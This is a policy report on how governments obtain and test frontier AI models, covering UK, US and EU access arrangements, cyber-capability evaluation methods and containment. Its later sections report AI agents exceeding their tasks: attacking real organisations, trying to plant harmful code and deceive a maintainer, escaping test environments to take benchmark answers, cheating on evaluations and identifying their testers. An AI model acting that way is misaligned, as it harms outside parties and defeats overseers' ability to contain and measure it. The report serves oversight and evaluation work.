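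The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. British and American hospitals run the same software, so a delay in giving a British agency the model also delays its search for weaknesses in Britain's own systems. Britain also had a diplomatic interest. Burnham was at the United Nations that week, presenting UK AISI as a leader in international AI safety, a role the institute would find difficult without the newest models. In public, officials played down the problem and stressed how closely the two governments worked together.

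The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) dates the news to 11 October. The next day Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

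When asked how secure the arrangement was, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. But he was very confident that British scientists would be able to test the current models.

The length of the interruption depends on where one starts counting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days, from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, at least 41 days passed between the launch and Narayan's announcement. Open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in cyber abilities, so a 41-day delay uses up between a fifth and a third of a government's time to prepare.

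The cause of the first refusal is also unclear. LBC says the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which fits the company's remark about coordinating with the government. But the press learned of the request more than three weeks after the launch, and none of these reports gives its date. Anthropic may have acted partly on its own judgement.

The episode is an example of a danger described in the previous section, that partners may be most likely to withdraw when doing so does the most harm. American officials became more protective of these models because the models had become better at hacking, which was also why Britain wanted to test them.

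Britain has kept the voluntary system since then. At the end of November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would then depend on Britain's access to models. That access depends on American companies and the White House.

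### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has had a legal route to obtaining models for testing since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It normally starts by requesting documents. Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), allows it to request the technical documentation a developer must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance with the Act. The EU AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request.

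Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access to the model itself. The EU AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation. The Commission's request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and fines for refusal, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

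The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how much the Commission can ask for. The list includes:

- access through an API, or the internal access that the company's own employees have
- the source code and the weights
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers are using it

The Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that a company can't obstruct a test by providing slow access. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would expose the test. The logging rule is a legal solution to the secrecy problem that American evaluators handle with classified facilities.

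The Commission may also hire outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with one over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This flexibility is probably necessary, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working for the companies that make them.

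On paper this goes well beyond anything Britain or the United States is known to have negotiated, but in practice the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an Agence France-Presse report in the New Indian Express, counted more than 30, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity.

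In November the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU AI Office had used some of its requests to ask the largest companies how they used external experts to test their models and how they monitored models on the market. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

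Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had so far sent only requests for information. The Commission is not publicly known to have obtained a model under Article 92.

The EU got access to two advanced models in 2026 through negotiation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced nothing definite. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Months of argument followed over what ENISA would be allowed to do, and in June Anthropic said it needed the US government's permission.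 The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though ENISA had not been given Mythos 5.1.

That confirmation came less than six weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the prospect of a legal demand may have helped. But the long negotiation and the easing of American export restrictions explain the timing just as well. A Commission spokesperson credited "constructive engagement".

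#### Whether the law reaches unreleased models

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (SpringLex, *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*). Pre-release testing takes place during that period. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected while a company is developing and testing a model.

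The Commission disagrees. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. That might cover an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a European company, but the Commission would have much weaker grounds for examining a new model before launch if it had caused no trouble. Until the Commission tries to use Article 92 on an unreleased model, or a court rules, the article is a firmer basis for testing released models than unreleased ones.

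The Commission also has to be willing to use the power. The EU AI Office employs around 125 people, which Benifei considers far too few. An EU official admitted to AFP that Brussels may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who wanted to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early because they thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

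### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that safety research needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed the call to slow down.

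Evaluators embedded in a company could see things that an institute would miss. External testers usually get a nearly finished model for a limited time, but several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators could look at models in training, models that the company never intends to sell, and the precautions around both. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which strengthens the case for embedding evaluators.

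The value of this arrangement to a government depends on its terms. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them, they are in much the same position as the company-selected auditors whom Stein and colleagues consider unsuitable for high-risk work. An institute would gain more if it commissioned the evaluation, appointing the evaluators itself and letting them report a serious danger to it without the company's approval.

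Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order might stop a British evaluator from using a model even inside the company's own offices.

The AI Act could give embedded evaluation some legal support in Europe. According to Virkkunen, developers of very capable models must already have external experts test them. A company might meet this requirement by embedding evaluators, and the EU AI Office could then use Article 91 to ask what the evaluators had been allowed to see.

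| Route | Basis | What testers can get | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI's agreements | Memorandums and later agreements | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards; tests in classified settings | The developer or the US government |
| UK AISI's agreements | Voluntary arrangements | Models before release | The developer, in practice also under pressure from the US government |
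| EU AI Act | Articles 91 and 92 | Documents, then anything up to code, weights and employee-level access | A developer that accepts the penalties; possibly a foreign export ban |
| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Potentially internal models and work in progress | The company, unless a contract or law prevents it |
| Open-weight download | The model's public release | The weights | Nobody, once the institute has a copy |

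### Could Britain have secured its access?

Narayan's remark suggests that a country without frontier developers can never own access to frontier models. The events of 2026 support him for unreleased closed models. Britain had a well-funded institute, good relations with the companies and a close alliance with the United States, but it still lost access to at least one model. The EU had a far larger market and a new law, but it didn't get Mythos 5.1 either.

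Having the developers at home is not enough, though, because OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle refuse to give US CAISI a model. The American government's advantage is that it can pressure companies in its own territory and restrict their exports, and it has shown that it can keep a model from others. To guarantee access for its own testers, a country would need both the developer within its jurisdiction and a law that compels the developer to provide the model.

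The claim is also too broad if it covers every kind of access, because an institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. A foreign developer that gave an institute a copy of a closed model's weights also could not easily take them back. Few companies are likely to agree to this, because the weights are their most valuable property, and the institute would have to protect them from thieves and spies.

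Some British politicians and an EU official conclude that their countries should develop more technology of their own. A domestic frontier developer would give an institute at least one model to test that Washington couldn't withhold. But testing that model would reveal little about the safeguards on American models, which attackers could still use against British hospitals.

A different remedy would be a British law requiring developers to provide their models for testing. Such a law would have changed Anthropic's position on 1 September, because a refusal would have had legal consequences in Britain and the company could have told the White House that it was obliged to cooperate. According to the reports, the White House made a request, which a company can more easily turn down if another government's law requires it to.

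But a law modelled on the EU's might not have covered Mythos 5.1, because the model went only to American organisations and nobody had offered it for sale in Britain. Parliament would have to apply the duty to any developer doing business in the country, including for models it had not yet released there. Even a law that covered the model might still have failed, because the US government could have replaced its request with an export order, as it had done in June. Anthropic would then have faced conflicting laws, and it would probably have obeyed the government that controls its headquarters, staff and computers. It might even have left the British market.

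The European experience is only partial evidence on this point, because the Commission's powers were a month old when Mythos 5.1 came out and it isn't known to have demanded the model. Nobody has yet seen a developer choose between complying with an Article 92 decision and following the wishes of the White House. The EU case does show that a legal power doesn't by itself get a regulator access to a model. A British statute would most likely have given Narayan more leverage and perhaps shortened the interruption, but it could not have guaranteed access if the American government was determined to block it.

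### Models that need no permission

An institute can test a released closed model by opening an account like any other customer. It needs no special agreement and sees the same product as the public. But the model's ordinary safeguards are on, so the institute may underestimate what the model could do for someone who got around them. The developer can also log the tests or close the account. And release in one country doesn't guarantee availability in another. The American restrictions of June 2026 affected foreign users of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was never on general sale.

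Open-weight models give an institute much more freedom. Its engineers can keep the test questions secret and retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a capable attacker might. They can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. A smaller institute with the necessary computers and engineers could examine GLM-5.2, as UK AISI and US CAISI have done.

An institute limited to open-weight models would always be some months behind the frontier. It would still be studying something important, because criminals can run these models without a company watching.

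Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should prepare for less certain access to models by taking on other work, such as supporting British evaluation firms and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. None of that work would replace early access to a model like Mythos 5.1. But testing open-weight models would keep the institute's methods and staff in practice while access was interrupted, so they could start on a withheld model the day it arrived.

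## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Before testers receive a model to evaluate for dangerous capabilities, they need to know which danger they are looking for. After they have finished testing, somebody has to decide what the score means and who should hear about it. UK AISI's 2026 cyber tests are a useful example of the whole procedure because the institute published its results, many of its doubts about them, and an account of one test that went badly wrong.

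### Choosing a threat and writing the tasks

Testers begin by picking a specific attack, because they can't test for "cyber risk" in general. AI researchers know what models have recently learned to do, while security agencies know how real intrusions happen and where attackers tend to get stuck, which is where help from a model would do the most harm. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, has much of this security knowledge.

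The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring national security information into their tests. This is slightly overstated, since private security firms also investigate network break-ins. But a firm mostly sees its own clients' networks, and it has no authority to decide which threats a country should prepare for first. If a government let a contractor choose which threats to test for, it would probably get tests of whatever the contractor already knew how to measure.

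UK AISI then turns the threat into two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Software can check the answer, so these challenges are easy to repeat, but each one tests a single skill. A real attack involves dozens of steps across several machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from the first reconnaissance to full control. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of systems that operate industrial equipment.

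An outside firm could write such tasks, but the main risk for the government is that they would leak. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may score well on the test and still fail on an unfamiliar network. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that UK AISI would not publish its detailed methods and results, to prevent manipulation. Similarly, in the US, NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that measures models against data the agency keeps sequestered, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A contractor that also works for developers would have a conflict of interest if it held this material.

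Keeping the tasks also lets an institute compare models over time. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that UK AISI could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms because it has run the same cyber-skill tests since 2023. This is only partly true, because the institute has also added harder tests as models improved, and The Last Ones has a much shorter history. But if each new contractor brought its own questions, the institute would have no consistent series of results. It can prevent this by owning the questions and the scoring code, even if somebody else wrote them.

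### Setting a human baseline

A score of 22 steps out of 32 means little to a minister, so testers estimate how long a skilled person would take to do the same task. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take about 20 hours of human work.

The institute has firmer baselines for its narrow suite, a larger set of self-contained tasks. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its staff timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take an expert 16 minutes, under a fixed limit on how much the model could write.

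The institute can estimate the speed of progress by tracking this measure over time. In November 2025 it estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become nearly three times longer at the first rate and nearly six times longer at the second, so a government that planned around the older figure would expect tasks about half as long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

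The baselines are weakest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure the limit of its ability. The February estimate of the doubling time doesn't depend on any one model, though, since leaving out a single model moves it only to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement is reassuring because METR uses different tasks, but both organisations assume that the time a person needs is a fair measure of difficulty, and models struggle with some quick jobs and finish some long ones easily.

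Timing human experts on the test is the easiest step to commission. Security companies employ many people who break into networks professionally, and an institute loses little by paying them to take the test. But the institute should choose the participants itself and keep each participant's times, because a slow group of experts would make every model look more impressive.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

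The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompting, tools and computing power to bring out everything a model can do. If they do it badly, the government gets false reassurance, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed for an attacker with better ones.

Test results depend heavily on how much computation a model is allowed. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and a token limit restricts how long a model can work on a problem. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates its trend and up to 100 million on the cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, models were still improving when they reached the higher limit. UK AISI acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do, but without it models succeed too often for the trend to be calculated. UK AISI therefore needs a low limit to compare models over time and a much higher one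 to judge the danger.

A token budget that seemed large enough last year may be too small for this year's models, which gain more from extra tokens. In a study with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. It later showed that raising the token limit also changes estimates of how fast the most capable models are improving.

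Testers can also miss a dangerous capability by making too few attempts. If a model can complete an attack 30% of the time, a tester who tries three times has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it succeed. With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. Testers who get a model for only a few days may not have time for enough attempts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous.

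The developer is in some ways best placed to do the elicitation, because its engineers know how the model was trained and which tools suit it. But it has an interest in a low score if a high one could delay a launch. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that after the incidents of summer 2026, some commentators wondered whether developers were instead showing off how powerful their new tools were. A government can't easily tell which bias is affecting a result unless its own testers also know how to draw out a model's full capabilities. The sensible arrangement is for those testers to take the developer's advice on prompts and tools and then run the model independently.

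### Running the test and reading the score

During the test, the model works as an agent, choosing and carrying out its own actions inside a sandbox, a set of virtual machines meant to isolate it from everything else. A cloud company can supply the computers, and a contractor can operate them. Whoever operates them is also responsible for containing the agent, which is difficult.

A sandbox may reveal information about who runs it, even if the agent inside cannot escape. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform had identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. Such leaks are a problem for measurement as well as security, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

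The table shows the results on the two cyber ranges. A "checkpoint" is a saved version of a model. Anthropic gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint after the first round of tests.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed from start to finish | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
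| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its first version completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval), and chance alone could easily produce the difference between 3 and 6. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is stronger evidence that it was better. A government that tests one version of a model shortly before launch may therefore be relying on an outdated result.

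An attacker also needs only one success. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. But that calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as was the case in this test. UK AISI says its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

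A government needs people who can read the record of what an agent did during a test, because the score alone can mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial systems, so the test hardly measured its skill at attacking those systems. An official who saw only the score might have concluded that it lacked that skill. A score can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task doesn't always prove the skill that the task was meant to measure.

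A contractor can do much of that reading, but officials have to be able to question its interpretation. A government would lose more by completely outsourcing this step than any other.

### Telling the developer and ministers

The developer needs enough detail to fix what the testers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a July 2025 security test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. US CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from using them. The testers then found a way round those protections that worked about half the time. Recognising that the weaknesses were serious required specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI. If the testers had stopped at their first result, they would have given OpenAI a much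 milder warning.

Ministers need to know what the government should do, and how sure the testers are. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme. This advice is basic, but it follows from the finding that the model had succeeded against networks with weak defences. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, results also go to national security partners and to the institute's counterparts abroad.

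An outside evaluator can draft the technical report, provided its contract requires it to report serious findings to officials and the company at the same time. A quick warning matters because repairs can't start until it arrives. In a speech covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan said that Britain's central vulnerability-monitoring service has helped cut the time for fixing known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. If a report stayed with a developer for a month, most of that improvement would be lost.

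### What the developer's own tests would have told the government

Most testing still happens inside the companies. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all assess their models before and after release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says the aim is to find out whether a model could increase risks to public safety, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or mount an advanced cyber-attack. An institute's stated aim is much the same.

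The British government would have learned from these tests that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, probably sooner than it did from UK AISI. Anthropic had already limited the model to vetted organisations for that reason. A developer can also test versions that it never shows to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations during research, before employees use a model for practical work, and again before customers get it. An institute that sees only one or two versions near the end of this process can't match that coverage.

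Anthropic's tests could not have compared Mythos with GPT-5.5 on the same private range. UK AISI had access to both models and found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. If only Anthropic's model had been able to do this, Anthropic's decision to restrict access would have contained much of the danger. Because a second company's model could do it too, Britain had to plan for attackers who might get this ability elsewhere.

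The government would also have had to trust Anthropic's choice of tasks and its account of the results. Business Standard describes a November paper in which Anthropic itself argued that single-prompt tests and counts of how often a model refuses may not reveal how it behaves in real situations. A company that publishes such criticism is probably not trying to hide the problem, but a government can't check the company's improvements without tests of its own.

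Companies and institutes may also disagree about which results matter. Anthropic has customers in many countries, while UK AISI has to think about British hospitals and power stations. A developer has no particular reason to simulate a British network, and the NCSC would be reluctant to give it the information it would need.

### Tests built from secrets

Some of the most useful test questions are secret because they would reveal what a government knows. Anyone who reads a question about a weak point in a weapons programme learns that the weak point exists. A classified evaluation therefore needs cleared staff, a secure place to run the model, and the developer's help in setting it up there.

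US CAISI's agreements with developers allow for tests of dangerous capabilities, but the centre's role is more to coordinate these tests than to run them. NIST staff are unlikely to know whether a model's answer about a weapon would help someone build it, so evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. A specialist from a defence or intelligence agency can judge the answer without publishing the reasons.

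Secrecy also limits what allies can learn from each other. Suppose US CAISI tells UK AISI that a model gives real help with a particular kind of attack, but can't share the test questions. The British testers can pass on the warning, but they can't repeat the test or judge whether the questions were any good. They have to take the result on trust, much as a government does when it relies on a developer's own results. The two institutes' joint test of the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 shows that cooperation is easier when neither the model nor the result has to be kept secret.

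Allies can still share an unclassified version of a test, but they need to know whether it is a good substitute. The government that holds the secrets can run both versions and check whether the models rank in the same order of danger. If the rankings match, its allies can use the unclassified version with more confidence; otherwise, the government can at least tell them not to rely on it. The comparison takes extra work and has to be repeated for new models, because a new model might do well on the unclassified questions and badly on the classified ones.

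The American total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which Edwards took from NIST, is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It doesn't separate classified tests from ordinary ones. It also can't be compared with the British AI Security Institute's total of more than 30 models tested by December 2025, because one model may go through several evaluations. Secret testing may well be the most valuable thing US CAISI does, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

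### Keeping a test contained

A cyber evaluation gives a capable agent an aggressive goal, often with the developer's safeguards switched off. Whoever runs the test, whether a developer, a contractor or a government, therefore has a duty to keep the agent's actions within it. In 2026, testers of all three kinds failed to do this.

In late July, UK AISI compared two cyber ranges by testing seven models on them, in 122 runs in total. The models had access to the open internet because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that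 person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in about one in five of the 43 runs it took part in. That rate applies only to this test, and most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity. The conditions were unusual, and the institute couldn't be sure how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Even so, the rate is far too high for a tester to treat such actions as a remote possibility.

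The incident report describes the institute's own mistakes. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some of the instructions made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. But these errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also broke the limits in some runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The institute had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security systems raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff stopped everything within about an hour of finding out.

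The Indian Express reported two failures by developers around the same time. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from a third party's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic blamed mistakes in setting up the environments. In an internal test, OpenAI's agents had exploited weaknesses in their environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face.

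The causes were different and call for different remedies. UK AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose. Anthropic's problem was an error in an environment that someone else provided, and each party may have assumed that the other had closed the connection. A contract for such work should specify who controls the network, who watches the agents while they run and who can stop them. OpenAI's environment was supposed to be closed, but the agents found a way out, which no contract would have prevented.

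On 16 October 2026 three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. Under the practices, these organisations should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, assess the risks beforehand, and start or resume a test only when their leaders are satisfied. The practices rightly apply to a tester because of what it does, whoever owns it. Since they are voluntary, a government that commissions a test should write them into the contract.

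### Do the failures favour public ownership?

The incidents don't show that a public institute is better at containing agents than a company. UK AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found three breaches in more than 141,000 runs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's counts actual break-ins across many kinds of test, while UK AISI's includes unsuccessful attempts in a single, unusually permissive exercise.

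A better argument for public ownership is that an institute has less to lose by pausing tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and could resume most of its work only at the end of September. A contractor in that position might lose its income, and a developer might miss a launch date. But commercial pressure evidently doesn't always prevail, since Anthropic also paused the tests in question and OpenAI says it has held back a model that needed more safety work.

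The pause also hurt Britain. It was still in force on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. Even with access, the institute would apparently have had to delay the riskiest cyber tests for several weeks. Ministers who worried about losing access to models therefore had a second problem in the pause itself, which better containment would have prevented.

A public institute also needs an outsider to check its account of an incident. Narayan told The Indian Express that UK AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". This is true of the hour after the alarm but too favourable about the three days before it, and a minister naturally wants to defend his own institute. UK AISI said in its incident report that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still settling the scope. A government that otherwise does the work itself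 would be sensible to use an outside evaluator in this way.

The difficulty of containment may be a reason for a smaller country not to run this kind of test itself. Even UK AISI needed the NCSC's support to rebuild its defences. An institute with only a few engineers might be safer commissioning the test from a specialist or limiting itself to simulations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for British firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure, so that the national accreditation body could certify those firms. Containment ought to be one of the requirements, since a firm testing a model for a power company could otherwise endanger someone else's network.

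Whoever runs these tests has to accept some loss of realism. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, and it has added live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. OpenAI says it has gone further and now trains its frontier models without any live internet connection. A test without internet access may understate the danger, because the agent can't download an attacker's usual tools. Simulation can restore some of the lost realism. In September UK AISI used simulations to study the behaviour behind its own incident without putting any real project at risk. It found that, in these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

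### Gaps that a pre-release test leaves open

Institutes have concentrated their testing on the weeks before a launch, assuming that a model becomes dangerous when customers get it. Even a perfect evaluation at that point would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices that developers and evaluators use to manage risk, especially now that some risks appear during development. It sets out the technical practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent. The institute based them on three years of testing and on its work with developers and other technical bodies, including its American counterpart, and hopes they will later inform formal standards.

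UK AISI is well placed to write such guidance, partly because it has made some of the mistakes itself, but it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. To check whether a company follows the guidance, UK AISI would need to see how the company trains and tests models it may never release. That requires much more access than a pre-release test does, and developers can currently refuse to give it.

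## Building staff, computing power and testing tools

UK AISI would need both the company's permission and engineers who could understand what they saw to check how a company trains and tests unreleased models. An institute's technical capability consists of specialist staff, computing power, secure facilities, evaluation software and research funding. Some take years to build and others can be rented within days, so a government with little money doesn't have to buy them all at once.

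### Specialist staff

Staff take longer to build up than computing power or testing tools. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the time its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported on the year to March 2026, almost three years after the government announced the taskforce that became the institute.

Pay is the main obstacle to hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the limit that applies to nearly all US government workers. Senior researchers get at least five times that limit. Some also hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for a government to employ them as impartial testers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that a typical specialist at US CAISI earns $195,200 a year and costs about $350,000 once the centre's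 running costs are included.

An institute can borrow people faster than it can hire them. Other US agencies can lend staff to US CAISI without charge, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from bodies such as universities. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements too piecemeal to support even a small version of the centre. They are also weak in an emergency, because an agency that has lent out its best cyber specialist will want that person back when a dangerous model appears. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with terms agreed in advance so that the institute can appoint them quickly.

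### The estimate of hundreds of auditors

Stein and colleagues' estimate for a large jurisdiction comes from two calculations. In the first, they divided the number of public employees who audit each of the other industries by that industry's revenue, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American AI industry's revenue in 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has about 29 auditing staff for every billion dollars of industry revenue, which would mean roughly 720 for AI.

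| Industry | Public auditing staff in the US | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Civil aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities, radio devices and accounting | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 |

The range is so wide that the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. The highest figure is the least reliable, because it depends on about 36 nuclear staff and a guess that their industry earns roughly half a billion dollars a year. Where an agency didn't publish how its employees divide their time, Stein and colleagues often assumed an equal split among its duties. Their method would also double the number of auditors if the industry's revenue doubled, even if the same few companies still made all the frontier models. The researchers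 acknowledge this problem and call their figures a first, simplistic estimate.

Their second calculation adds up the work of running four demanding kinds of test on a single new model: attacks by outside experts, attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects. Each would take 10 to 100 people for a month, so all four would take 40 to 400 person-months. A government that ran all four on one new model every month would need 40 to 400 staff all year round. These ranges date from early 2024 and may be badly out of date, but they show how the estimate could reach "hundreds" of staff.

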